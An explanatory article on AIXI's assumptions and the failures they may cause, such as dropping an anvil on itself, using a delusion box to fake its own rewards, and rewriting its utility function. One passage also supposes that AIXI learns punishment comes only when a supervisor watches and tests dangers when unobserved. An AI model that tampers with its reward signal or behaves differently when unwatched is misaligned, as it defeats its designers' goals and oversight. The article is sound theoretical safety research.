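# Which assumptions of AIXI cause which failures: the agent-world boundary, rewards read from percepts, and incomputability

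## What does AIXI assume about itself, its rewards and its world?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in a world it initially knows nothing about. At each step it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives less weight to the more complicated ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), combining sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. Sequential decision theory defines the best actions for an agent that has the correct probabilities for its world, and Solomonoff's theory gives a way to predict a sequence without them. The name comes from Hutter's notation AIξ, in which the Greek letter xi stands for the agent's probabilities.

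Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program would learn or solve tasks in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he called it a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. No computer can run AIXI, because its rule for choosing actions adds up contributions from infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

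In theory, though, AIXI's behaviour follows from its definition, and some of it looks strange. AIXI might crush its own hardware, feed itself false rewards or stop exploring too early. The definition combines assumptions about the boundary between agent and world, how reward reaches the agent, which worlds are possible and how far ahead the agent plans, so a failure alone does not show which assumption caused it.

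### Actions, percepts and value

The agent and environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions drive motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

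A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. The theory treats the policy as the whole agent, so its equations include neither the agent's hardware nor its working memory. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and latest action. Unlike most research on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), AIXI's theory does not assume that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the next one. An environment may hide most of its state, react to events from long ago, and contain traps the agent can never escape.

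The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows that policy. Leike defines it as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\text{history before } t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen given the history, $\gamma_k$ is the weight that a reward at step $k$ carries, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all weights from step $t$ onward. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 as long as every reward lies in that range.

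The weights fix the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. An agent with a known lifetime of $m$ steps can weight the rewards from all of them equally and ignore any that come later. An agent with no fixed lifetime usually needs discounting, which means weights that shrink over time, because an endless sum of rewards may have no finite total. If each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by 1 per cent, then 99 per cent of the total weight falls on the next 459 steps. Other schemes let the horizon lengthen with age. Hutter remarked in 2000 that people seem to plan this way, looking ahead for perhaps as many years as they have already lived.

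If the agent already knew the true environment, $\mu$, it would only have to plan, by finding the policy with the highest value in $\mu$. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and did not consider it new, since it is ordinary sequential decision theory. It is useful as a control case because its failures cannot come from ignorance of its environment.

### The decision rule

AIXI faces the same task without knowing $\mu$. For a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, the rule that Hutter gives for its action at step $k$ fits on a single line. With $e_i$ for the percept at step $i$ and $r_i$ for the reward in it, the rule is

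$$\text{action}_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\left[\,r_k+r_{k+1}+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are short for all the actions and all the percepts from step 1 to step $m$.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that serves as the environment, taking in actions and printing percepts. The last sum includes every program that would output exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. AIXI learns only by removing from this sum the programs that don't match the history. The square brackets contain the total reward from the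 present step to the end of the agent's life.

To the left of the bracket, the rule alternates between sums and max operations. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might send, and each max picks the agent's best next action. Their order follows the order of events, because the agent will choose $a_{k+1}$ only after it has seen the percept of step $k$. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action itself instead of its score.

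A small example shows the effect of the alternation. Suppose that only two environments fit the history so far, and that the program for the first is one bit shorter than the program for the second, which gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Button B gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. With one step left, AIXI presses A, because B has an expected reward of 1/3. With three steps left, it presses B first. This lowers the expected reward for that step but reveals which environment is the real one, so AIXI can choose the better button for the other two steps. The expected total is 1/3 for the first press plus 2/3 for each of the other two, or 5/3, against 3/2 for pressing A throughout.

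So AIXI explores without being separately instructed to, but only while it expects exploring to increase its reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In the first of the two environments, AIμ would never press button B.

### The universal prior

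AIXI's weights also have a second form, which makes the comparison with AIμ plainer. In place of individual programs it uses a mixture of environments, each of which may itself involve chance:

$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions})$$

Here $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Hutter showed that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. AIXI is AIμ with the true environment $\mu$ replaced by the mixture $\xi$.

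The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are the universal prior. An environment with a 10-bit description starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description with about one in a million, but no environment in the class starts at zero. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule, increasing the share of environments that gave the actual percepts a high probability. The description lengths, and therefore the weights, depend on the universal computer's programming language. Hutter considered this unimportant, but Leike showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes the agent misbehave drastically.

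The sum runs over the worlds AIXI considers, which are called lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures in Hutter's theory. Each of the three parts of that name describes a property of these worlds.

A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than one. Suppose that at some step an environment sends percept 0 with probability 1/2 and percept 1 with probability 1/4, and in the remaining quarter of cases its program runs forever and prints nothing. The missing 1/4 is the semimeasure loss at that step.

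"Chronological" means that a percept may depend on past and present actions but not on future ones. For example, a chronological vending machine can drop a can because the agent has pressed the button, but not because the agent will press it tomorrow.

"Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach the probability from below, with estimates that never fall. For example, an environment might pick a program by tossing coins and show a 1 if that program ever halts. One can estimate the probability of a 1 by running all the candidate programs side by side and, as each one halts, adding its probability of being picked to the total. The estimate might be 0.2 after a thousand steps and 0.3 after a million. It approaches the true probability, but there is no general way to tell how far below it the estimate still is.

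The class includes semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that they can't be filtered out because no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will keep producing output or stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, but it can also be interpreted as only a defect in the predictions.

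With this prior, AIXI learns to predict any computable environment along the history that actually unfolds, but not necessarily for actions it never tries. Hutter adapted Solomonoff's proof to show that the expected squared gap between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all steps, is finite, with a bound proportional to $K(\mu)$ apart from a constant. The gap therefore shrinks to zero along that history. Leike points out that the agent learns the value of its own policy this way, but may never test a better policy because it wrongly rates that policy lower.

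No agent could do well in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 1 brings the maximum reward forever and action 0 brings nothing, and in the other the outcomes are reversed. Any agent will therefore fail in one of the two. AIXI is optimal only on average, so it can still do poorly in a particular environment. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

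Hutter also pointed out that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property is no reason to prefer AIXI. AIXI's value as a gold standard depends on its prior.

### Four assumptions

AIXI's rule assumes that a boundary separates the agent from its world, that reward arrives as part of the percept, that the agent has a universal prior and unlimited computation, and that its horizon may have no end.

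The boundary assumption, or dualism, is that the agent's policy lies outside the environment, which can influence the policy's choice of actions through percepts but cannot alter the policy itself. Hutter originally described the agent and environment as two machines that share a pair of tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a working tape that the other cannot access. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is computing the player.

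In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such a player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, smaller than it, and made of the same material. Leike considers the dualistic picture accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, because the environment there runs the agent's computations.

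AIXI's reward is part of its percept. Hutter split the agent's input into a regular part and a "credit" because he thought humans would eventually be the environment and would want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. AIXI's decision rule adds up the credits that arrive. It has no term for what the credits are supposed to measure, and Leike's thesis explicitly sets aside the question of where the reward comes from. If part of a robot's reward tracks its battery level, as Hutter suggested in 2012, then a faulty gauge that always reads "full" raises the total as much as a full battery does.

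The universal prior covers every computable world, and AIXI evaluates all of its hypotheses instantly. This breadth is a strength because our own universe may well be among those worlds. Leike points out that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But the prior leaves out AIXI itself, which is incomputable, while its hypotheses are computable or close to it. As Genewein and colleagues observe, AIXI therefore cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of its environment.

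AIXI's hypothesis class does not contain AIXI itself. This gap has a different source from the assumed boundary between agent and world, though the two are easy to confuse. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that removes the boundary by predicting its own actions together with its percepts, but the process that generates those actions still lies outside the hypothesis class.

Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. A known lifetime would fix the horizon, but people often decide how long to run a system based on its output, and every discounting scheme introduces a time scale that somebody has to choose. Letting the lifetime go to infinity removes the arbitrary number, but Hutter found an environment in which even AIμ then postpones its reward forever.

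### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

When a failure follows from AIXI's definition, neither slow hardware nor a narrow model can explain it, because the agent has unlimited computing power and considers every computable world. Martin and colleagues add practical reasons for theoretical work, which can guide the construction of general agents, make their behaviour easier to understand, and help people work out how to control them before anyone knows how they will be implemented. They also warn that the agents people build will be computable and may behave differently from AIXI.

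How far these lessons apply beyond AIXI is debatable. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a foil, an agent they feel they understand, and observe that its dualistic assumptions appear throughout the current best theories of rational agency. On their account, a fault in those assumptions therefore affects much more than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues see a considerable gap between the theory and present-day AI, which they compare to the gap between thermodynamics and instructions for building a modern engine. They also argue that training a very large model to predict text can count as a rough, resource-limited approximation of AIXI's kind of prediction, but they do not consider the argument conclusive.

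In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and listed questions about how it would behave. One was whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. He thought it probably wouldn't, because it would lose too much later reward by dying early. Another was whether it would kill itself, which he said depended on whether its upbringing had led it to expect maximal or minimal reward after death. He described many of these questions as essentially unexplored, but thought they could be settled mathematically because the agent is fully formal.

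Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. The Alignment Forum's entry on this argument calls it the *Anvil Problem*. None of AIXI's hypotheses allow for an event in the outside world to change the computation that chooses its actions.

The delusion box is a device in the environment that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts, including its rewards. The puzzle is why an agent might use the device even if it is intelligent enough to understand it and predict that using it would hide the real world.

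## How can one tell which assumption causes a failure?

One way to find out which of AIXI's assumptions causes a failure is the removal test, in which one changes a single assumption, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the failure persists.

An assumption is necessary for a failure if the failure disappears when that assumption alone changes. It is sufficient if the failure appears in a minimal model that contains it and none of the other candidate assumptions. Both results apply only to one failure in one kind of world, because a failure also depends on what the world contains. For example, an agent can drop an anvil on itself only in a world that has anvils, whatever its assumptions.

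In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a comparison of this kind using AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run because it considers only programs up to a length *l* and gives them a limited time *t*. Soares imagines AIXItl controlling a robot that could exchange cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100. The trading partner agrees only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory hold a simple program that commits the robot to the exchange. AIXItl can choose what goes into the output register but not what the other registers contain, so it never gets the $100, however often it plays. The full AIXI would fail for the same reason. Since the computable version also fails, incomputability is not necessary for the failure.

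### Where the test can mislead

One failure can hide another. If an agent spends its whole life using a delusion box, we can't observe whether it would have dropped an anvil on itself.

The test can also miss a cause when a failure has more than one. Suppose an agent does not know that anvils break computers and believes it would carry on without its computer. If only one mistake is corrected, the agent may still drop the anvil because of the other. Neither mistake is necessary for the failure, although each can produce it alone. The minimal model reveals such causes because it contains only one possible cause at a time.

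Some failures affect every learner. An agent that has to find out by trial which actions are deadly may die whatever it assumes about itself, because it can't learn from a fatal experiment. A commenter on Soares's post similarly objected that any agent without detailed prior information about its world, not just a variant of AIXI, would probably rewrite its own code into something useless. Bill Hibbard gives a human example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*: someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head. From outside, this looks much like AIXI's accident with the anvil, but an inaccurate model of the world is enough to explain it.

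Rob Bensinger's mock dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* contains an answer to this objection. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, points out that people also struggle to predict the effects of changes to themselves that they have never tried. Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, replies that people can watch others die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about themselves, because they see themselves as the same kind of thing. He argues that AIXI cannot draw conclusions about itself in this way. If he is right, AIXI should be compared with another learner that has seen the same evidence, and a death counts against AIXI's assumptions only if that learner would have avoided it.

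A simpler way to exclude ignorance is to test an agent that already knows its environment, as AIμ does.

### Four agents and an anvil

In a small invented example of the test, an agent lives for 10 steps. At each step it can work or use a delusion box, and at the first step it can instead drop an anvil on its own hardware. Every action has a sensor reading, which is the reward the agent observes, and a true value, which is what its designers care about.

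Working gives a sensor reading of 0.8 per step, and the true value is also 0.8. The box makes the sensor read 1 while the true value is 0. The anvil gives 0.9 once, in both the reading and the true value, and then destroys the machine.

The agent knows all of these payoffs, so it has nothing to learn. It is also computable, since an ordinary computer could compare all 1,536 possible plans in an instant. Its four versions differ in whether they foresee that the anvil will stop them from acting and in whether they add up sensor readings or true value. The versions that don't foresee the anvil's effect are right about the payoff each action would have at each step. They overlook only that a crushed machine can't send any more actions.

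The table gives the total that each version expects from the plans that matter.

| Agent | Expects to act after the anvil? | Adds up | Box throughout | Anvil, then box | Anvil, then work | Work throughout | Choice | Choice without the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Sensor readings | 10 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 8 | Box | Anvil |
| B | No | Sensor readings | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | Box | Work |
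| C | Yes | True value | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8 | Anvil | Anvil |
| D | No | True value | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | Work | Work |

Agents B and D both foresee their death and differ only in that B adds up sensor readings and D does not. B uses the box and D works, so counting sensor readings is necessary for the delusion in this world. It is also sufficient, because B has no other fault. B's choice gains the designers nothing, because ten steps with the box have a true value of 0.

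Agents C and D both count true value and differ only in what they expect to happen after the anvil drops. C never touches the box, but it drops the anvil, expecting a total of 8.1, and gets 0.9. The mistaken expectation is therefore necessary and sufficient for self-destruction here.

Agent A has both faults but shows only one of them. Correcting its view of death turns it into B, which behaves exactly as A does, so an observer might conclude that the mistake was harmless. Correcting what A counts instead turns it into C, which destroys itself at the first step, so someone who made this correction first could easily blame it for the self-destruction.

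The two failures can therefore occur separately, and neither requires incomputability, an unlimited horizon, or ignorance of the environment. Incomputability and long horizons may still cause other failures, or make these two worse in AIXI itself.

Without the box, an agent that mistakenly expects to go on acting will drop the anvil for any reward above 0.8, the reward for the one step of work it thinks it is giving up, whereas an agent that foresees its death would require more than 8.

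The anvil is within reach only at the first step because even Agent D would drop it at the last. Dropping it then would bring 0.9 rather than 0.8, with no later steps to lose. This would be a good trade for the designers too, at least if the hardware were worth nothing to them afterwards. Self-destruction is a failure when it rests on a false expectation or loses more than it gains, and a fixed lifetime can leave the agent with little to lose.

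### What the example takes for granted

The model assumes that Agents A and C have the mistaken expectation, but does not prove that an agent with AIXI's boundary assumption would have it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) lends the idea some support, noting that AIXI takes it as given that its future versions will choose maximising actions. But an agent can expect to go on choosing and still predict that none of its choices will bring reward. It would then value the anvil at 0.9, as Agents B and D do, and leave it alone.

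Writers disagree about what AIXI would predict. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil strikes. Rob answers that it is hard to say, but suggests that an AIXI raised in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. But if the missing probability in AIXI's predictions is the probability of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, even an agent outside its world need not expect to live forever.

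The example also treats true value as a number that Agents C and D can add up. Real designers would have to specify what they value in a form the agent can use, which is a hard problem. Because the payoffs are invented, the example shows that the two failures can occur separately but not how often either would occur.

### Earlier attempts to separate AIXI's problems

Ring and Orseau came close to this design in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They first gave a delusion box to agents modelled on AIXI, with code that nothing could alter, and then let the environment read and rewrite that code. Mortality therefore cannot explain the first result. They also considered versions that know the true environment, which rules out ignorance as the cause of those agents' behaviour.

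Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can change the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it needs its code intact to keep collecting false rewards. This agent is a forerunner of Agent B because it takes account of its mortality and still uses the box.

Ring and Orseau's comparison of different goals isolates the cause less well. Of the four kinds of agent they studied, only the knowledge-seeker avoids constant use of the delusion box. But it differs from the reward-seeker in its horizon as well as its goal, since it counts only a single distant step while the reward-seeker counts every step up to a limit. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs and are not specific to AIXI. If they hold for reward-seeking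 agents generally, AIXI's particular prior cannot be what makes it use the box.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal counterpart to the mistaken expectation. In its model, an action can replace the policy that will choose the next action, either through deliberate reprogramming or by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An agent makes "ignorant" predictions if it assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, even after an action that replaces it, and "realistic" predictions if it takes the replacement into account. Agents A and C make ignorant predictions, while B and D make realistic ones.

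Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function (the rule that scores how good a history is). The second condition matters because an agent might otherwise give itself an easier goal. They imagined a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A delusion box, which they treated in a companion paper, instead leaves the utility function alone and falsifies the evidence that goes into it. Their two conditions are thus not quite the two that separate Agents A to D, although both pairs include foresight about one's own future actions.

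Everitt and Hutter (2018) applied the same approach more widely in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They classified the ways a reward-driven agent can come to pursue something other than what its designers want, and described how to remove each source of misalignment.

Bensinger argues in a dialogue, without a formal comparison, that AIXI's way of learning is a poor foundation for real agents because it is dualistic, not because it is incomputable. He cites AIXI's apparent belief in its own immortality, its concern only with its own percepts, and its failure to improve itself as indirect signs of this dualism. Comparing the four agents suggests that concern only with percepts is an unreliable sign. Agent B has this concern but does not expect to outlive its hardware, and Agent C is the reverse. Xia makes a related point in the dialogue, insisting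 that learning from rewards and AIXI's method of prediction are separate issues.

### Can one assumption change alone?

The ten-step world sets the agent's foresight and goal separately, so either can change without the other. AIXI's assumptions are harder to isolate. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the differences between AIXI and embedded agents like Emmy are entangled. For example, an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, and then it would be unclear which actions and percepts belong to the agent.

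The boundary assumption and the universal prior are also connected. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI predicts its own actions, but its hypothesis class does not include the agent itself, which also affects those predictions. A failure of this variant may therefore not be due entirely to its new treatment of the boundary.

Soares ran into the same difficulty with the trading robot. Connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code would let it make the required commitment, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not carry over. Once the agent had rewritten its code for the first time, it might not even have a model of its environment.

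## Does believing it stands outside the world lead AIXI to destroy itself?

Yudkowsky made the anvil argument in a blog comment, replying to a claim that AIXItl would be a working AI given enough computing time. In the comment, which *Anvil Problem* quotes in part, he predicted that both AIXI and AIXItl would drop the anvil to test some hypothesis that promises a reward for doing so. He added that AIXI could not understand drugs, let alone suicide.

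Orseau and Ring (2012) stated the worry more cautiously in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, writing that an agent may tend toward very risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory. Before Wyeth and Hutter studied the question together, Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none.

### Two claims in one argument

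Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that receives actions and returns percepts.
2. The rule that chooses the actions lies outside these programs, so none of them describes an event that changes the rule.
3. AIXI therefore plans as though it will go on choosing the best action at every later step, whatever happens to its computer.
4. Some hypotheses promise a reward for dropping the anvil, and AIXI can't rule them out until it has tried.
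5. AIXI sees nothing to lose, so it tries.

The first three steps concern what AIXI can represent, and they follow fairly directly from its definition. In the comments on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Cyan imagines a hypothesis that simulates AIXI's surroundings in detail, including its body and wiring. If a laser cut the simulated machine in half, the simulated output wire would still carry whatever action AIXI was considering, because the decision rule inserts the action there. Soares argues in the same discussion that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its own reasoning, but would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them.

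The last two steps of the argument are about what AIXI will do, and they need more premises. AIXI can expect to keep choosing actions that have no effect. Its hypotheses include programs that respond normally until the anvil falls, then ignore every action and return a reward of zero. An AIXI researcher who commented anonymously on Bensinger's essays gives a milder example. Suppose that from step 718 onward, choosing action 1 has the effect of action 2. AIXI would think it had chosen action 1 and would see the wrong arm move. If a program can compute the change, this is another environment in AIXI's class. A crushed computer is an extreme case, in which every choice has the effect of doing nothing.

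AIXI's decision then depends on how probable it considers such an outcome. Suppose it has 100 steps left and receives a reward of 0.5 at each step by working, for a total of 50. If the anvil is harmless, AIXI gets a reward of 1 for dropping it and then continues working, for a total of 50.5. If the anvil wrecks the machine, AIXI gets the 1 and nothing afterwards. With only these two possibilities, AIXI drops the anvil if it considers the probability of wrecking the machine to be below about 1 per cent. At 2 per cent it leaves the anvil alone, even if it doesn't know that the machine does its thinking.

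AIXI could still drop the anvil if a third hypothesis predicted that doing so would bring a reward of 1 at each of the 100 steps. It would gain as much if that hypothesis were right as it would lose by wrecking the machine, so it would drop the anvil whenever it considered the two about equally likely. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore requires AIXI to give too little weight to the hypotheses on which the anvil makes its actions useless, and to have seen nothing that would correct this.

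Yudkowsky also mentioned in his comment an assumption that AIXI always gets a chance to recover its losses. Some theorems about AIXI's performance need such a condition, but its definition does not. AIXI can consider environments with traps and expect a loss to be permanent.

### Would AIXI take the danger seriously?

In the discussion under *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger grants that AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that simulate an expert on AIXI, who could give good advice about avoiding damage. But he doubts that these programs would have a reasonable prior probability. For every program that predicts the effects of damage correctly, he expects a simpler one that fits the whole history equally well but then predicts incorrectly.

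Cyan had the opposite intuition. A program that describes the world by general laws predicts that a smashed computer stops working. To predict that one particular computer will keep controlling a robot after an anvil has flattened it, the program needs an exception, which takes extra bits. Another commenter, itaibn0, pointed out that every hypothesis AIXI uses must already single out that computer, because it has to specify where actions enter the world and where percepts leave it. The exception might therefore add very few bits. Nobody in the exchange calculated the lengths of the programs, so it doesn't settle how much weight AIXI would give each hypothesis.

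Experience could change the weights. Itaibn0 imagines AIXI running on several machines in different cities that share their data. Destroying one stops AIXI from observing or acting in that city. After a few such losses, the simplest prediction would be that losing every machine means losing all influence. A sceptic replied that AIXI might learn only that destroying a certain building in New York makes New York look black, and asked why it should care. Because AIXI maximises reward, the answer depends on whether it needs to act in New York to earn reward.

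In a related scenario by the commenter dankane, AIXI discovers a computer whose outputs always match its own. It tests the connection by making a trivial change to the computer at an unimportant moment, and then protects it. Bensinger found this plausible but objected that AIXI would still regard the computer as a tool, and that people experiment more carefully on their own brains than on a useful toy. Dankane answered that if AIXI can affect the world only through this computer, the risk of losing all influence is enough reason to be careful.

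The disagreement is partly about whether AIXI would expect to find another way to act without its body. In the dialogue, Rob suggests that AIXI might think of its body as an obstacle and expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once the body is gone. He compares it to people who accept that brain damage impairs the mind but believe that destroying the brain completely sets the mind free. By contrast, according to Wyeth, who discussed the question with him, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. Hutter also expects AIXI to form a model of its body by watching its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hand when they write.

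Some readers doubted the comparison because pain protects people whatever they believe about souls, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Wyeth replied that designers could give a robot sensors that lower its reward when something harms its body. The designers would not have to explain to AIXI what its body is, and it could learn to avoid the signals before it knew what they meant.

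The anonymous researcher relied on the general defence that any learner can die from an act it has never tried, and added that knowing its own algorithm would not change this. In the comments on his dialogue, Bensinger responded by separating mistakes caused by too little data from mistakes caused by a biased prior. AIXI's designers could hardly blame it for the first kind. But AIXI is meant to be a universal standard for learning, which should go wrong only when its data are misleading, and Bensinger argued that the anvil problem reveals a fault in the prior itself. His argument therefore again depends on the disputed weights.

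### Can rewards teach AIXI to be careful?

Xia, AIXI's defender in *The Problem with AIXI*, proposes to train AIXI to be cautious. A supervisor would lower the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil or plays too close to a volcano. AIXI would learn to avoid these dangers without understanding death. The anonymous researcher likewise compared the supervisor to a parent, and thought the job might be easier than raising a teenager because AIXI explores only as much as it expects will benefit it.

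Rob objects that some dangers give no warning. A supervisor can keep AIXI away from cliffs by punishing it for approaching them, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement can destroy it. Xia then suggests damage that AIXI can survive, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. Rob points out that this works badly when the tampering affects AIXI's memory, because AIXI may forget both the tampering and the lesson.

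He also argues that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. It would learn that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and might test the cliff when nobody is watching. Small punishments would not deter it if it assigned enough probability to a large reward at the bottom. A punishment roughly as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect might deter it, but avoiding that punishment could then dominate the rest of its behavior.

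Most of these difficulties come from relying on a supervisor's rewards. A reward-driven agent that fully understood its own hardware would also notice when nobody was watching, but it would have another reason to stay away from the edge, because it would know that a fall would end its work. AIXI lacks this knowledge and has to rely on training instead, and Rob's examples show where that training is likely to fail.

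### Could AIXI conclude that its actions do nothing?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a different failure would come first. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he argues that an approximation of AIXI running on a physical computer would learn physics, come to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and start to behave erratically.

He imagines the computer in an indestructible box with one wire for input and another for output. The laws and starting conditions of the universe have a short description, from which the agent can infer everything else, including the workings of the box. Identifying the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Two models predict the agent's percepts perfectly. In Model 1, the agent's chosen actions determine the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, including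 the signal on the output wire, and the model doesn't use the agent's chosen actions.

Christiano estimates that Model 2 is about 10,000 bits shorter, because it needs no description of how the choices control the wire. AIXI would therefore consider it $2^{10{,}000}$ times more probable, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Since no observation distinguishes the two models, experience would never reduce this ratio.

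Model 2 predicts the same future whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Christiano expects the agent's actions to be determined instead by odd models whose lengths fall between those of Models 1 and 2. In his example, Model 3, the agent's choices usually have no effect, but it receives a large reward if it ever outputs one particular string of 19 bits. The agent tries the string, gets no reward, and moves on to a similar model with a different string. Christiano expects arbitrary behaviour of this kind, though not this exact sequence.

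Christiano thinks the agent would face the original anvil problem if it somehow accepted Model 1, because it would regard its control of the output wire as independent of its computer. In the anvil argument AIXI is too sure that its choices will keep having an effect, whereas in Christiano's it makes the opposite mistake of being too sure that they never had one.

An approximation of AIXI might avoid this problem because it can't simulate a universe that contains its own computer. It could check Model 1's predictions about the output wire at almost every step but Model 2's at only a few, so it might prefer Model 1. Christiano thinks this protection is fragile. A sensible agent should be able to believe a physical explanation without checking every step, as people do, and an agent that could watch its own hardware would have further evidence for Model 2.

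In a comment under Christiano's essay, Wyeth replies that AIXI doesn't need a physical explanation of its own actions. Hutter's definition gives each hypothesis the actions as input, and the hypothesis has to predict only the percepts that follow. For example, suppose the environment copies each action back to the agent as its next observation. A very short program can predict these observations by repeating its input. A program that ignores the input and works out the same actions from physics is longer, because it has to contain a description of the agent's computer.

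The reply is less decisive in the universe that Christiano describes, because the short description of that universe already includes the computer. Model 2, like Model 1, therefore needs no extra description to account for the agent's actions, while Model 1 still has to specify where the choices enter the world. Wyeth's point is stronger in a realistic setting, where AIXI works with a partial model of its surroundings and would have to lengthen it to include every detail of the machine in the box. Model 2 could not be exact for AIXI itself, because no computable physics can produce the choices of an incomputable agent.

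Wyeth also expects that hypotheses in which the agent's actions have no effect will cancel out. Model 2 adds the same amount to the expected reward of every action, so it can't change which one is best. Another commenter extends this to Model 3, which has a twin that punishes the same string instead of rewarding it. If both have the same length, the expected reward and punishment cancel. But their weights would have to match extremely closely. If the rewarding version is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of its twin, and the difference still far exceeds the weight of Model 1. Christiano considers it outlandishly unlikely that all the strange models cancel.

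### When others can read the code

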